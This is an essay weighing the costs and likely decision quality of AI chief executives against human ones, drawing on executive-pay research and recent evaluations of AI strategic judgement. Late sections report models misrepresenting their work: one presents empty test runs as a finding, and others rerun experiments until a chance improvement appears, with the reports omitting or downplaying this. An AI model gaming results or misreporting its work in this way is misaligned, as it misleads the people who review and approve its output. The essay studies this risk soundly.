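Heavy use of AI at work costs far more. The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about 3,000 times the yearly cost of the CEO-Bench company. The researchers set many agents to write code and run experiments, which an executive might not need. OpenAI also sells the models, so list prices overstate its own cost.

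A real firm would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Both simulations keep the company's records in a tidy database, whereas many of a real company's records are scattered across emails, contracts and minutes. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, each of whom produces 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) of messages and documents a day. An AI that read everything once would process 70 million tokens a day, which would cost $700, or $175,000 over a working year. A large firm could afford that much of AI's supposedly unlimited attention, but the estimate covers only reading, which is the first step in making a decision.

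| Use of AI | Basis | Model fees per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running one company in CEO Arena (GPT-6 Astra) | List prices, adjusted for missing records | About $140 |
| Running the company in CEO-Bench (Claude Fable 5) | Fees for the best run | About $190 |
| Reading everything that 10,000 employees write | Invented example | $175,000 |
| Median researcher at OpenAI | List prices, 250 days | $600,000 |

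All of these numbers will soon be out of date. Total spending can rise even as prices per token fall, because firms find more for the models to do. Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, but three more doublings would take the median researcher's use to $4.8 million a year, about as much as the median public-company chief executive earns.

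Even at $600,000 a year, the model fees come to about 3% of the median S&P 500 chief executive's pay, but about four times the average manager's wage. A firm could therefore give an AI executive as much computing as an OpenAI researcher uses and still spend less on fees than on a chief executive's pay, but it couldn't save money this way for each middle manager it replaced. Middle managers account for the largest total wage bill, even though the largest possible saving per job is at the top. AI would reduce that bill only if one system could do the work of many managers, or if each manager's work needed far less computing.

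### What model fees leave out

CEO-Bench gave the AI a database with 19 tables and 34 ready-made tools for acting on what it found. A real firm would have to build the equivalent from its accounting, sales and personnel systems, keep it working as those systems changed, and decide which confidential information the AI may see. It would also have to start recording some information, such as what a supplier promised in conversation.

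Someone has to notice when the system fails to make a decision. In CEO Arena, nearly 5% of the language models' decision periods ended without a valid decision, usually because the model had used up its allowance. The simulator then kept the company's previous policies in place, which in a real firm could mean reordering stock that nobody wanted.

Reviewing an AI's proposals is likely to cost more than running the AI, particularly if highly paid people do the reviewing. A chief executive who earns $17.7 million and works 62.5 hours a week for 48 weeks costs about $5,900 an hour. An hour she spends reviewing a proposal costs as much as 22 of Fable's best runs in CEO-Bench. Such reviews cost nearly $1.8 million if they take up a tenth of her year, and the firm saves nothing if it keeps her on full pay only to do them.

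A firm could use cheaper reviewers, but they would need to be good enough to spot a bad ten-year plan and senior enough to stop it. People with both qualities are often executives already. Checking therefore costs the most when a person must approve every decision and the least when the AI has full control.

Insurance for an AI executive is harder to price. Companies usually buy cover for legal claims against their directors and senior managers, and insurers base premiums partly on past claims. They have almost no past claims involving an AI chief executive, so they might charge a lot, exclude the AI's decisions or refuse cover.

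Many countries also require company directors to be human, and American law requires the principal executive of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Someone who signs for a machine's decisions will want to be paid for the risk, even if they only sign. If they investigate properly first, they are also doing part of the old executive's job.

### The saving as a share of revenue

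Few firms have experience of these extra costs, so the estimates below rest on assumptions. The large company has revenue of $13.1 billion, the average in Porter and Nohria's study of chief executives' time, and pays the S&P 500 median. The mid-sized listed company has revenue of $1 billion and pays C-Suite Comp's median. The small firm has revenue of $5 million, and its owner takes the median wage of an American chief executive.

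The large firm's model fees match those of OpenAI's median researcher. The mid-sized firm spends half as much, and the small one spends $20 a day for 250 working days. The large firm also employs five people to check the model's work, at a cost of $400,000 each. The other costs are guesses.

| Yearly amount | Large listed firm | Mid-sized listed firm | Small owner-run firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |
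| Chief executive's pay | $17.7 million | $4.75 million | $213,990 |
| Model fees | $600,000 | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Integration and data | $2 million | $600,000 | $20,000 |
| Human checking | $2 million | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance and people with legal duties | $1.4 million | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost of the AI substitute | $6 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Saving | $11.7 million | $2.75 million | About $114,000 |
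| Saving as a share of revenue | 0.09% | 0.28% | 2.3% |

The calculation also assumes that only the chief executive leaves, that revenue and the quality of decisions stay the same, and that shares cost the owners their full value when granted. It leaves out severance pay and the benefits missing from the official wage data. The assumption most favorable to AI is that the rest of the staff take over the chief executive's meetings, negotiations and persuasion at no extra cost.

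The result for the large firm hardly depends on the guesses, because even a free AI substitute would save only 0.14% of revenue. Opening the second factory two years too early would cost the firm $21 million, nearly two years of that saving, so the quality of decisions matters far more to such a firm than the chief executive's pay.

The large firm could also save about $13 million a year just by hiring a human chief executive at the mid-sized firm's $4.75 million, which is slightly more than the AI saves it in the table. The Economic Policy Institute thinks firms could do this safely because, it argues, chief executives' pay reflects their power over boards rather than rare skill. Chief executives earned 7.5 times as much as the top 0.1% of earners in 2023, compared with an average of 2.6 times between 1965 and 1978. If pay followed the market for talent, the Institute says, the two groups'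 pay should have risen together.

Others, such as the economist Steven Kaplan, think boards are paying the market price for talent. The faster rise in chief executives' pay does not by itself refute them, since the largest firms may have come to value a good chief executive more than other employers value their top earners. If the Economic Policy Institute is right, owners could get most of the saving by paying executives less, without automating anything. But if Kaplan is right, a cheaper executive would probably make worse decisions, and owners would need good evidence that a cheaper AI wouldn't.

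The large firm could save more by employing fewer of its other managers. Suppose it has 30,000 employees and the same proportion of managers as the American economy, about 7%. Its roughly 2,150 managers would earn about $312 million in total at the national average wage. Employing 10% fewer would save $31 million, or 0.24% of revenue, before the cost of the AI. But if the firm spent $600,000 a year on AI for each of the 215 managers it removed, it would spend $129 million, about four times the saving.

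The percentage is highest at the small firm, but also least certain. If the person running the firm earns the median wage of a general and operations manager, $105,770, the AI saves less than $6,000 a year, and the firm would lose money if checking took even a little longer than expected. Small firms have very little revenue to cover the fixed costs of setting up and supervising a system, so they would benefit most from a cheap standard product that needs little integration.

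Savings from AI are also harder to measure in owner-run firms. About 27% of American chief executives work for themselves, and many owners live on the firm's profit instead of a fixed wage. In a small shop, the owner may hire staff, train them and check the quality of the goods. If she gives half of this work to AI, she still needs an income, so the firm saves no cash unless she uses the spare time to earn money elsewhere or do work she would otherwise have paid for.

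## How much good and bad top decisions are worth to a firm

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) reports that chief executives' pay at the 500 largest American firms came to about 0.5% of earnings between 1992 and 2003. An AI that did the job for free would have saved the owners roughly that much. If its decisions had also lowered earnings by 1%, the owners would have lost about twice what they saved. So the value of automating the top job depends mainly on how much the chief executive changes the firm's results.

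Diamond (2026) describes two possibilities. If chief executives change results, a company that earns billions can sensibly pay one a few hundred million dollars. If they don't, it should hire one of the many equally qualified candidates for a few hundred thousand. Gabaix and Landier's model allows a third possibility, in which top executives are almost interchangeable but it still makes sense for firms to pay some of them several times as much as others.

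### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

Suppose the better of two executives would raise any firm's value by 0.01% more than the other. That difference is worth $10 million to a firm worth $100 billion, but only $100,000 to a firm worth $1 billion. The larger firm will outbid the smaller one, so the better executive will go there and earn at least $100,000 more than the other.

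With thousands of firms and executives, the same bidding pins down everyone's pay. Rank firms by size and executives by talent, so that the *n*th-best executive runs the *n*th-largest firm. If *S*(*n*) is the firm's value, *T*(*n*) the executive's talent, *w*(*n*) the pay and *C* the strength of talent's effect on value, then

*w*′(*n*) = *C* × *S*(*n*) × *T*′(*n*).

The dashes stand for the change from one rank to the next. The extra pay for a slightly better executive equals what the extra talent is worth to a firm of that size. Adding up these pay differences from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay.

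To do this addition, Gabaix and Landier need to know how size and talent vary with rank. Among large American firms, size is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth-largest is about a tenth the size of the largest. Talent has no direct measure, but for most familiar probability distributions, the gaps between neighbours near the top are proportional to *n*^(β − 1), where *n* is rank. Gabaix and Landier set β at 2/3 because pay then rises with the cube root of firm size (a firm eight times as large pays its chief executive twice as much), which roughly matches the data.

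They then use two numbers from around 2004. The 250th-largest firm was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. If that firm could swap its chief executive for the best one in the economy for a year, at no extra pay, its value would rise by

½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × ($8.34 million / $25 billion) ≈ 0.016%,

or about $4 million. In the model the best executive earns about $44 million more than number 250, so the firm would be foolish to make the hire.

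The 0.016% is the gain from one year with the better executive. In Gabaix and Landier's main version, that year's work raises the firm's earnings permanently. If the effect lasts only a year, the executive has to raise that year's earnings by about 0.24% to add the same 0.016% to the value of a firm worth 15 times its earnings. (Gabaix and Landier print 0.284%, apparently by mistake.) A firm that could have the best executive every year, still at no extra pay, would gain about $4 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, that is worth $51 million, or 0.2% of the firm.

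A simpler argument doesn't depend on the formulas. Suppose a better executive would cost the $25 billion firm an extra $25 million. If the firm doesn't make an offer, its board must expect that person to add less than $25 million, which is 0.1% of the firm's value.

Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, reached a similar conclusion with a related model. He found that pay varies mostly because firms differ, and that differences in ability are small and matter relatively little to shareholders. Still, in 2007 slides of the same title, he estimated that scarce ability at the 1,000 largest firms was worth $21–25 billion in total in 2004, compared with a case where every firm had an executive only as good as the one at the smallest of them.

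That comparison is close to what would happen if all 1,000 firms installed the same mediocre AI. Gabaix and Landier report that Terviö, using data for 1999, had estimated the loss at $25–37 billion, while the chief executives earned $5 billion in total. So if the AI had cost nothing and had been exactly as good as the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 chief executives, the owners would have saved $5 billion in pay and still been $20–32 billion worse off.

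Gabaix and Landier's formulas also imply how good an AI must be to replace each firm's executive without a net loss. A free AI at the *n*th-largest firm breaks even if it is as good as the human executive ranked *m*, where *m*^(2/3) = 3*n*^(2/3), which makes *m* about 5.2 times *n*. The 250th-largest firm could therefore accept an AI as good as the 1,300th-best executive. The tenth-largest firm would need one as good as the 52nd-best, and the largest would need one as good as the fifth-best. If the AI costs a third of the executive's pay, the multiple falls from 5.2 to 3.6. The standard is strictest at the largest firms because losses from worse decisions grow in proportion to firm size, while pay grows only with its cube root.

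The same formulas give the value of copying the best human executive into every firm. At the 250th-largest firm, a year of better decisions would be worth slightly less than half of what the firm pays its present chief executive. The share falls to about 39% at the tenth-largest firm and to nothing at the largest, which already has the best executive. So most of the benefit of a free copy would come from saving the salary. An AI better than any person could be worth far more, but a model fitted to human pay can't be used to estimate how much.

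### Whether pay is a good guide to talent

These estimates infer talent from pay, which works only if firms compete freely for executives, and they mostly don't. Jenter and Cziraki find that more than 80% of new chief executives are current or former employees or board members of the firm that appoints them, and that firms take a chief executive from another firm in only 3% of cases. If a board never considered hiring a better outsider, its failure to hire that person is little evidence of what they would add. Differences in talent could then be larger than pay suggests, particularly if an executive's skills depend on knowing one firm well.

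Pay may reflect more than talent. *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research, considers three explanations that can all be true at once: boards set pay to serve shareholders, executives extract more than they are worth, and regulation, tax and accounting rules affect pay.

The model's record over time is mixed. It explains why American chief executives' pay and the value of large firms both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, a later test by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, found that firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, and that firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22% over the next two years. But Autor (2026) notes in *Superstars and Mediocrities* that the relationship doesn't hold over a longer period. Executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier accept that their model doesn't fit those years unless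 it is modified.

If the model is right about recent decades, widespread automation would lower chief executives' pay, so replacing them would save less. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if a tenth of firms paid half as much as similar firms, every chief executive's pay would fall by 9%. By the same reasoning, if a fifth of firms replaced their chief executives with AI, pay at the rest would fall by about a fifth, and those firms would get part of the saving without using AI.

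Swedish military records suggest that intelligence is not what makes chief executives scarce. Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) matched the test results of more than a million men at age 18 with their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, so roughly one man in six scored at least as well. A high score on reasoning tests is therefore a poor predictor of an AI's value as an executive, as it is of a person's.

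### Executives who move, fall ill or die

Because some executives run several firms, researchers can study them without relying on pay. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers from one firm to the next. If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at another, the habit probably belongs to the manager. Such persistent differences explained a significant part of the variation in how firms invested, raised money and organised themselves. Managers with an MBA tended to be more aggressive, and those born earlier more conservative. They also found that a manager's style was related to the firm's performance, and that managers associated with better performance earned more and tended to work at better-governed firms.

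This is good evidence that the choice of executive matters, but it doesn't fully separate the executive's effect from the board's. A board that has already decided to expand may look for an executive who favours expansion. Managers who move between large firms are also unusual, because firms rarely recruit each other's chief executives.

Illness gets around part of this problem, since boards don't choose when an executive goes into hospital. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital stays to measure what happens when a chief executive is less available but still has the job. In their data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, the chief executive's absence significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend on skilled people.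 Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects.

That last result supports the view that AI will replace managers before it replaces chief executives, and counts against leaving the chief executive's post empty, as Weatherby imagined shareholders might. But studying hospital stays measures the cost of absence, which is different from the cost of poor strategy. A firm may lose money because nobody could sign a contract or calm a customer that month, and an AI that is always available might prevent some of those losses without having any strategic judgement. The firms were also small and mid-sized, according to INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen teaches, so the results may not apply to a company with 50,000 employees.

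In a 2010 paper with the same title, Bennedsen and colleagues found a similar pattern for deaths. The deaths of Danish chief executives were strongly correlated with declines in their firms' performance, while the deaths of board members were not. Performance also declined after a death in the chief executive's immediate family, when the executive was still in the post but presumably distracted. A chief executive's own death is harder to interpret, because the decline may come from the loss of a good decision-maker or from a badly prepared handover.

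Changing chief executives seems to be expensive in itself. Mello (2024) finds that succession plans reduce the losses when a chief executive leaves, and estimates from a model that requiring every firm to have one would raise shareholder value by 3%. An AI doesn't retire or die, so it could avoid some of these losses. But its supplier could withdraw the AI or replace it with one that decides differently, so the firm would need a plan for replacing it.

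### How much of the difference is luck

Management scholars usually study the CEO effect by estimating how much of the variation in firms' performance is associated with the year, the industry and the firm, and then how much of the rest is associated with who was in charge. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, changed this method in several ways to take better account of each executive's circumstances.

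Chance alone can produce a CEO effect in such a study. If a firm had four CEOs over 20 years, each serving for five, and its profits depended only on luck, average profits would still differ from one CEO to the next. On average, who was CEO would appear to explain (4 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 16%, of the variation in profits. If a study of this firm found a 30% effect, the usual correction for chance would cut it to about 17%.

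Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the measured CEO effect is chance. Quigley and Graffin replied in 2017 that the effect is real and large. Quigley et al. (2021) cite that reply as part of growing evidence for a "meaningfully large" effect, and add that the size of the effect depends on the country. Quigley is a party to the dispute, so the 2021 paper isn't an independent verdict. The two sides can disagree about similar data because, as the calculation above shows, executives don't stay long enough for luck to average out.

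Bris and Zargari give one of the lowest estimates (as described in Board Agenda, 2021). They conclude that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variation in stock returns, compared with 11% for global changes and 4% for national ones. They also conclude that earlier methods could not rule out that their results were due to chance.

However, 2% of the variation can amount to a great deal of money. Suppose a firm's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, meaning it typically differs from its average by about that much. Variation is measured as the square of the standard deviation, so an influence that explains 2% of it has a standard deviation of √0.02 × 30, or about 4 points. If the firm is worth $50 billion, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average would add about $2 billion in a year, a hundred times a salary of $20 million.

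The 2% and Gabaix and Landier's 0.016% measure different things. The 0.016% covers only the differences in talent that boards can recognise before they hire, and Gabaix and Landier say that true talent surely varies more. The 2% reflects actual results, including how well the executive happened to suit the firm. If both are about right, executives differ a lot in what they achieve, and boards can predict very little of that difference. A board choosing an AI would have the same difficulty, at least until many firms had used the system for years.

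Estimates that sort executives by their results are harder to interpret, because luck also affects those results. BCG, a consultancy, finds a gap of 15 points between the top and bottom fifths of chief executives at companies with more than $50 billion in revenue, and of 23 to 25 points in some fast-growing, technology-intensive businesses. But if all the executives were equally skilled and luck gave their results a standard deviation of just 5 points, the gap would still be about 14 points.

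How well an executive suits the firm may matter more than general ability. Bandiera and colleagues divide chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings with people from several functions, and "managers", who mostly meet one person at a time from core functions. Firms that hire leaders do better, apparently because some firms that need a leader have a manager, not because leaders are better for every firm. An AI executive copied into thousands of companies might suit many of them badly, unless each copy could adapt how it works to its company.

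### The break-even

Suppose an AI saves a firm worth $50 billion $20 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, the saving is worth $20 million / 0.08, or $250 million today, which is 0.5% of the firm's value. If the AI's decisions lower the firm's value by more than 0.5%, the owners lose money.

The owner-manager of a firm worth $2 million might draw $150,000 a year. The same calculation gives $1.9 million, nearly as much as the whole firm is worth.

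| Value of the firm | Yearly pay saved | Worth today at 8% | Share of the firm's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 million | $250 million | 0.025% |
| $50 billion | $20 million | $250 million | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | $4.75 million | $59 million | 5.9% |
| $2 million | $150,000 | $1.9 million | 94% |

The table assumes that the AI costs nothing. After paying for the AI and the people who check it, a large firm might save $11.7 million a year, which would lower the break-even for the $50 billion firm to about 0.3%. A lower discount rate raises the break-even. At 5%, a saving of $20 million a year is worth $400 million, or 0.8% of the firm's value.

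No study can measure a particular chief executive's effect on a firm's value to within half a percent. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has tried to predict how share values would change if boards replaced named chief executives. Its best candidate for Meta is Larry Culp of GE Aerospace, with a central forecast of a 3.4% gain and a range from a 20% loss to a 27% gain. That range is nearly a hundred times as wide as the 0.5% that decides whether automation pays.

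The small differences among top executives make this uncertainty harmless only if the AI stays within the same range. If the executives ranked 1 and 250 are within 0.2% of each other even over the long run, a cheap AI that falls somewhere between them is a bargain. But everybody in that comparison has survived decades of promotion and dismissal, so the data contain few people who would wreck a large company. An AI could make better decisions than most executives in ordinary years and then do something that no experienced executive would.

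Even rare failures of this kind could cancel the saving. For the $50 billion firm, the $20 million saved in pay is 0.04% of its value, so the expected loss exceeds the saving if handing control to the AI adds more than a one in 2,500 chance each year of wiping out the firm. If the disaster costs a tenth of the firm's value, the limit is one in 250. To be 95% confident that an AI destroys fewer than one in 2,500 firms a year, owners would need to see about 7,500 company-years without a collapse, such as 500 firms for 15 years. People ruin companies too, so only the extra risk counts against the AI, but a few successful trials could not show that the extra risk is this low.

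A small firm can tolerate far more. If the AI is free, the $2 million firm breaks even when the AI adds a 7.5% chance of failure each year, or about one in 13. The firm could also accept much worse decisions in ordinary years. At 8%, it earns $160,000 a year after paying its owner-manager $150,000, or $310,000 before. A free AI could lose nearly half of the $310,000 without leaving the owner poorer, provided she can earn $150,000 elsewhere. If the AI and its checking cost $100,000 a year, the saving falls to $50,000 a year, which at 8% is worth $625,000, or 31% of the firm's value.

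So the saving matters most in small firms, which is a problem for companies hoping to sell AI to the heads of large ones. But the Danish hospital records, which come from small and mid-sized firms, show that the boss matters there too, especially in family firms. Family firms don't always have a good boss, however. Gabaix and Landier cite two studies, by Pérez-González and by Bennedsen and others, which found that companies do worse when a founder's child takes over than when they hire a chief executive on the open market. Keloharju and Knüpfer also found that chief executives of family firms, especially heirs, stand out less from the general population in ability. A family choosing between an AI and a reluctant heir may therefore need a much less capable system than a large company would.

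## How well AI judges single strategic decisions

For a large firm, the saving from automating the top job disappears if the AI's decisions are even slightly worse than those of the person it replaces. The simplest way to compare an AI with a person is to have both make the same decision and see which does better. Researchers have done this with business plans, new products and research projects, and have also tested whether a chatbot improves executives' own forecasts.

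### Business plans

Early tests measured whether AI could impress professional investors and whether it agreed with them. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, read each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, covering the solution, the market and how to reach customers. Then 250 people with investment experience rated all ten plans, seeing either the human or the AI version of each without knowing which.

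The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and the raters were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. They did better only against the plans that the accelerator had rejected, and had about the same overall scores as the accepted ones. So even a weak model could write a plan that appealed to investors about as much as a successful applicant's. But the entrepreneurs had chosen the problems, which is a large part of the strategy, and nobody built the companies to see which plans worked.

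In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition, which 137 investors had already judged. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between two investors' scores was only about 0.25. Each plan had roughly four judges, so one more investor's scores would have had a correlation of only about 0.38 with the panel's average. The model agreed with the panel most closely about the plans' finances and least about how innovative they were, which fits Felin's worry that AI handles familiar ideas better than new ones.

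Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared several language models with human experts on two sets of 60 business models in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts' rankings. If a model picks the better of two plans 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven answers will be right about 75% of the time. A firm can easily ask a model the same question eleven times, but this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

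Both papers use experts' opinions as the standard, and experts can be wrong. A model that copied investors perfectly would also copy their errors.

### Thirty live ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided this problem by having people and models predict real results before anyone knew them. The forecasts covered 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All 30 launched after the models' training ended, so the models could not have read about them. The forecasters saw a 500-word summary of each project, without its name or the amount raised so far, and predicted which would raise the most.

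Nineteen models each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346 American managers together made the same comparisons, each judging three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

The main measure of accuracy was the rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. The formula can be reversed to show how many places a forecaster typically missed by.

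| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Typical miss (places out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | 6 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 9 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 11 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 12 |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 12 |

This is the best evidence so far that AI can beat experienced people at a business forecast. The gap between Gemini and the managers is far too large to put down to chance. The gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

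Choosing the best model after seeing the results also makes AI look better, since the best of nineteen is more likely to have been lucky than the best of three. Luck can't explain all of the result, because most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. But a firm would have had to choose its model in advance, and general ability was a poor guide to which models would do well. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite doing well on most common tests, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one.

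The test suited the models in other ways. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures that Kickstarter's customers see, and no investor could question a founder. The models also had an easier procedure, because choosing between two projects hundreds of times is less error-prone than ranking 30 at once. The managers had little reason to try hard, since they were paid $7.50 and had only a small chance of a bonus.

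Kickstarter funding is also a narrower measure than strategic success. A campaign ends within weeks, so researchers get results quickly, but those results show only how much money a description attracted, not whether the founders delivered the product or made a profit. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be unusually good at predicting what people will find appealing. That would help a firm choose which product to launch, but would be less useful for predicting whether a rival will build a factory first.

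Csaszar and colleagues found that, even with models that are now more than a year old, teams combining people and AI did no better than the best model alone. Newer models may well do better than the ones tested.

### Executives who consult a chatbot

Some executives make worse forecasts after consulting AI. *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. They first saw a chart of its recent price (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

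Everyone forecast the same share price, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how that price happened to move. If Nvidia had risen faster, the optimists might have been more accurate. The shift towards optimism is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the price moved. It also fits two 2026 studies of AI as an adviser that Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite. Kanis and colleagues found that using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but didn't necessarily improve their predictions, particularly when time was short. Camuffo and colleagues found that an AI system's design affects whether people question its answers or accept them.

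These studies measure how well people use AI's advice, not how well AI would decide by itself. An AI could forecast better than every executive in a firm and still worsen the firm's decisions if the executives followed it when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right.

### Choosing experiments

Research managers face a smaller version of the executive's problem, because they must decide which experiments to pay for before they know the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing a model's training data. A person or a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for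 each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

Each model's multiple is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiple of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a person. The multiple for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

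The experts still did some things better. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In business, failing to check in this way could lead a firm to expand a product line after one good quarter. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the submissions they classified, from either the models or the experts.

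### Why the same models fail at ordinary work

Models have done much worse on tests by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch gave them tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

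In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that, again, none met the staff standard. They all failed partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

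Epoch's results are compatible with those of Jaffe and Sherburn because the two tests reward different things. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a reliable score after each experiment, so the model can recover from a bad idea when it sees the score fall. Epoch's staff often have to work out for themselves what a good result would look like. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models.

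Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much seeing the score matters by hiding it on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiple fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had been able to see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against people who couldn't.

The pass marks also differ. A model can beat an expert in TasteVal without producing perfect work, whereas one serious fault is enough for Epoch to send a report back. A model that meets each of ten requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten only about 11% of the time.

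*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that combines the two kinds of work. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to invent a new way of training AI. They were given a way to measure success, but had to come up with the idea, carry it out and report on it themselves. The better result achieved 15% of the improvement in a recent paper by human researchers, after an adjustment for how much the method slowed training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Sol's report didn't mention this, and Fable's mentioned it only in passing.

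That last result matters for firms that want AI to propose strategies. Someone who approves a plan for a second factory may see only the AI's final report. If the AI had tried forty demand forecasts and presented the most favourable one, the plan would look much safer than it was.

A firm that tests prices and sees its sales every evening gets quick feedback, much like a model in TasteVal. A board considering a second factory won't know for years whether it chose well, so Epoch's results and those of Owen and Bye are probably a better guide than TasteVal to how AI would handle that decision.

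### Choosing the question

Strategic judgement includes deciding what to aim at, and the closest test of this comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared these proposals with summaries of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. They judged whether each study's method would answer its question, and how much the answer would teach us about something important.

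GPT-4's methods beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Since January 2026, almost all new models from OpenAI and Anthropic have beaten him on method, but mostly not on the choice of question. This seems to support the view that AI will be able to work out how to reach a goal before it is able to choose one.

But the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better, so the models' loss on that measure may mean little. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because it set all of their usable proposals against the best-known work of a long career. It may have given them an advantage on methods, since a proposal can rely on data that turn out not to exist, whereas Snyder had carried out his studies.

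Anthropic's TASTE benchmark avoids some of this disagreement by concentrating on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals where people tend to agree on which is better. Even on these pairs, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would choose the experts' preferred proposal only 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark scores models against experts' preferences, not the results of the research, so it can't show whether those preferences are right.

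If experts can't agree on which aims are good, a firm can't easily show that an AI chooses them badly or that its chief executive chooses them well. Whatever the tests find, the owners might reasonably keep the choice of aims for themselves because the firm is theirs.

### When rivals get the same advice

Good judgement is worth less to a firm if its competitors have it too. Suppose a start-up's founder would sell for $10 million, and an AI correctly estimates that the business is worth $14 million to any large buyer. If only one firm has this estimate, it could buy the start-up for slightly more than $10 million and gain nearly $4 million. If three firms have it, they will bid the price up to about $14 million, and the founder will get almost all of the gain. If the AI had been wrong and the business were worth only $9 million, the winning bidder would lose about $5 million.

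Csaszar and colleagues conjectured in a 2024 paper that strategies from the AI of the time would cluster around ideas common in its training data. The later Kickstarter test offers some evidence on how similar the models' judgements are. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the 30 projects very similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, whereas the three investors agreed only modestly with one another. Competing firms using different versions of GPT-5 would therefore have backed many of the same projects.

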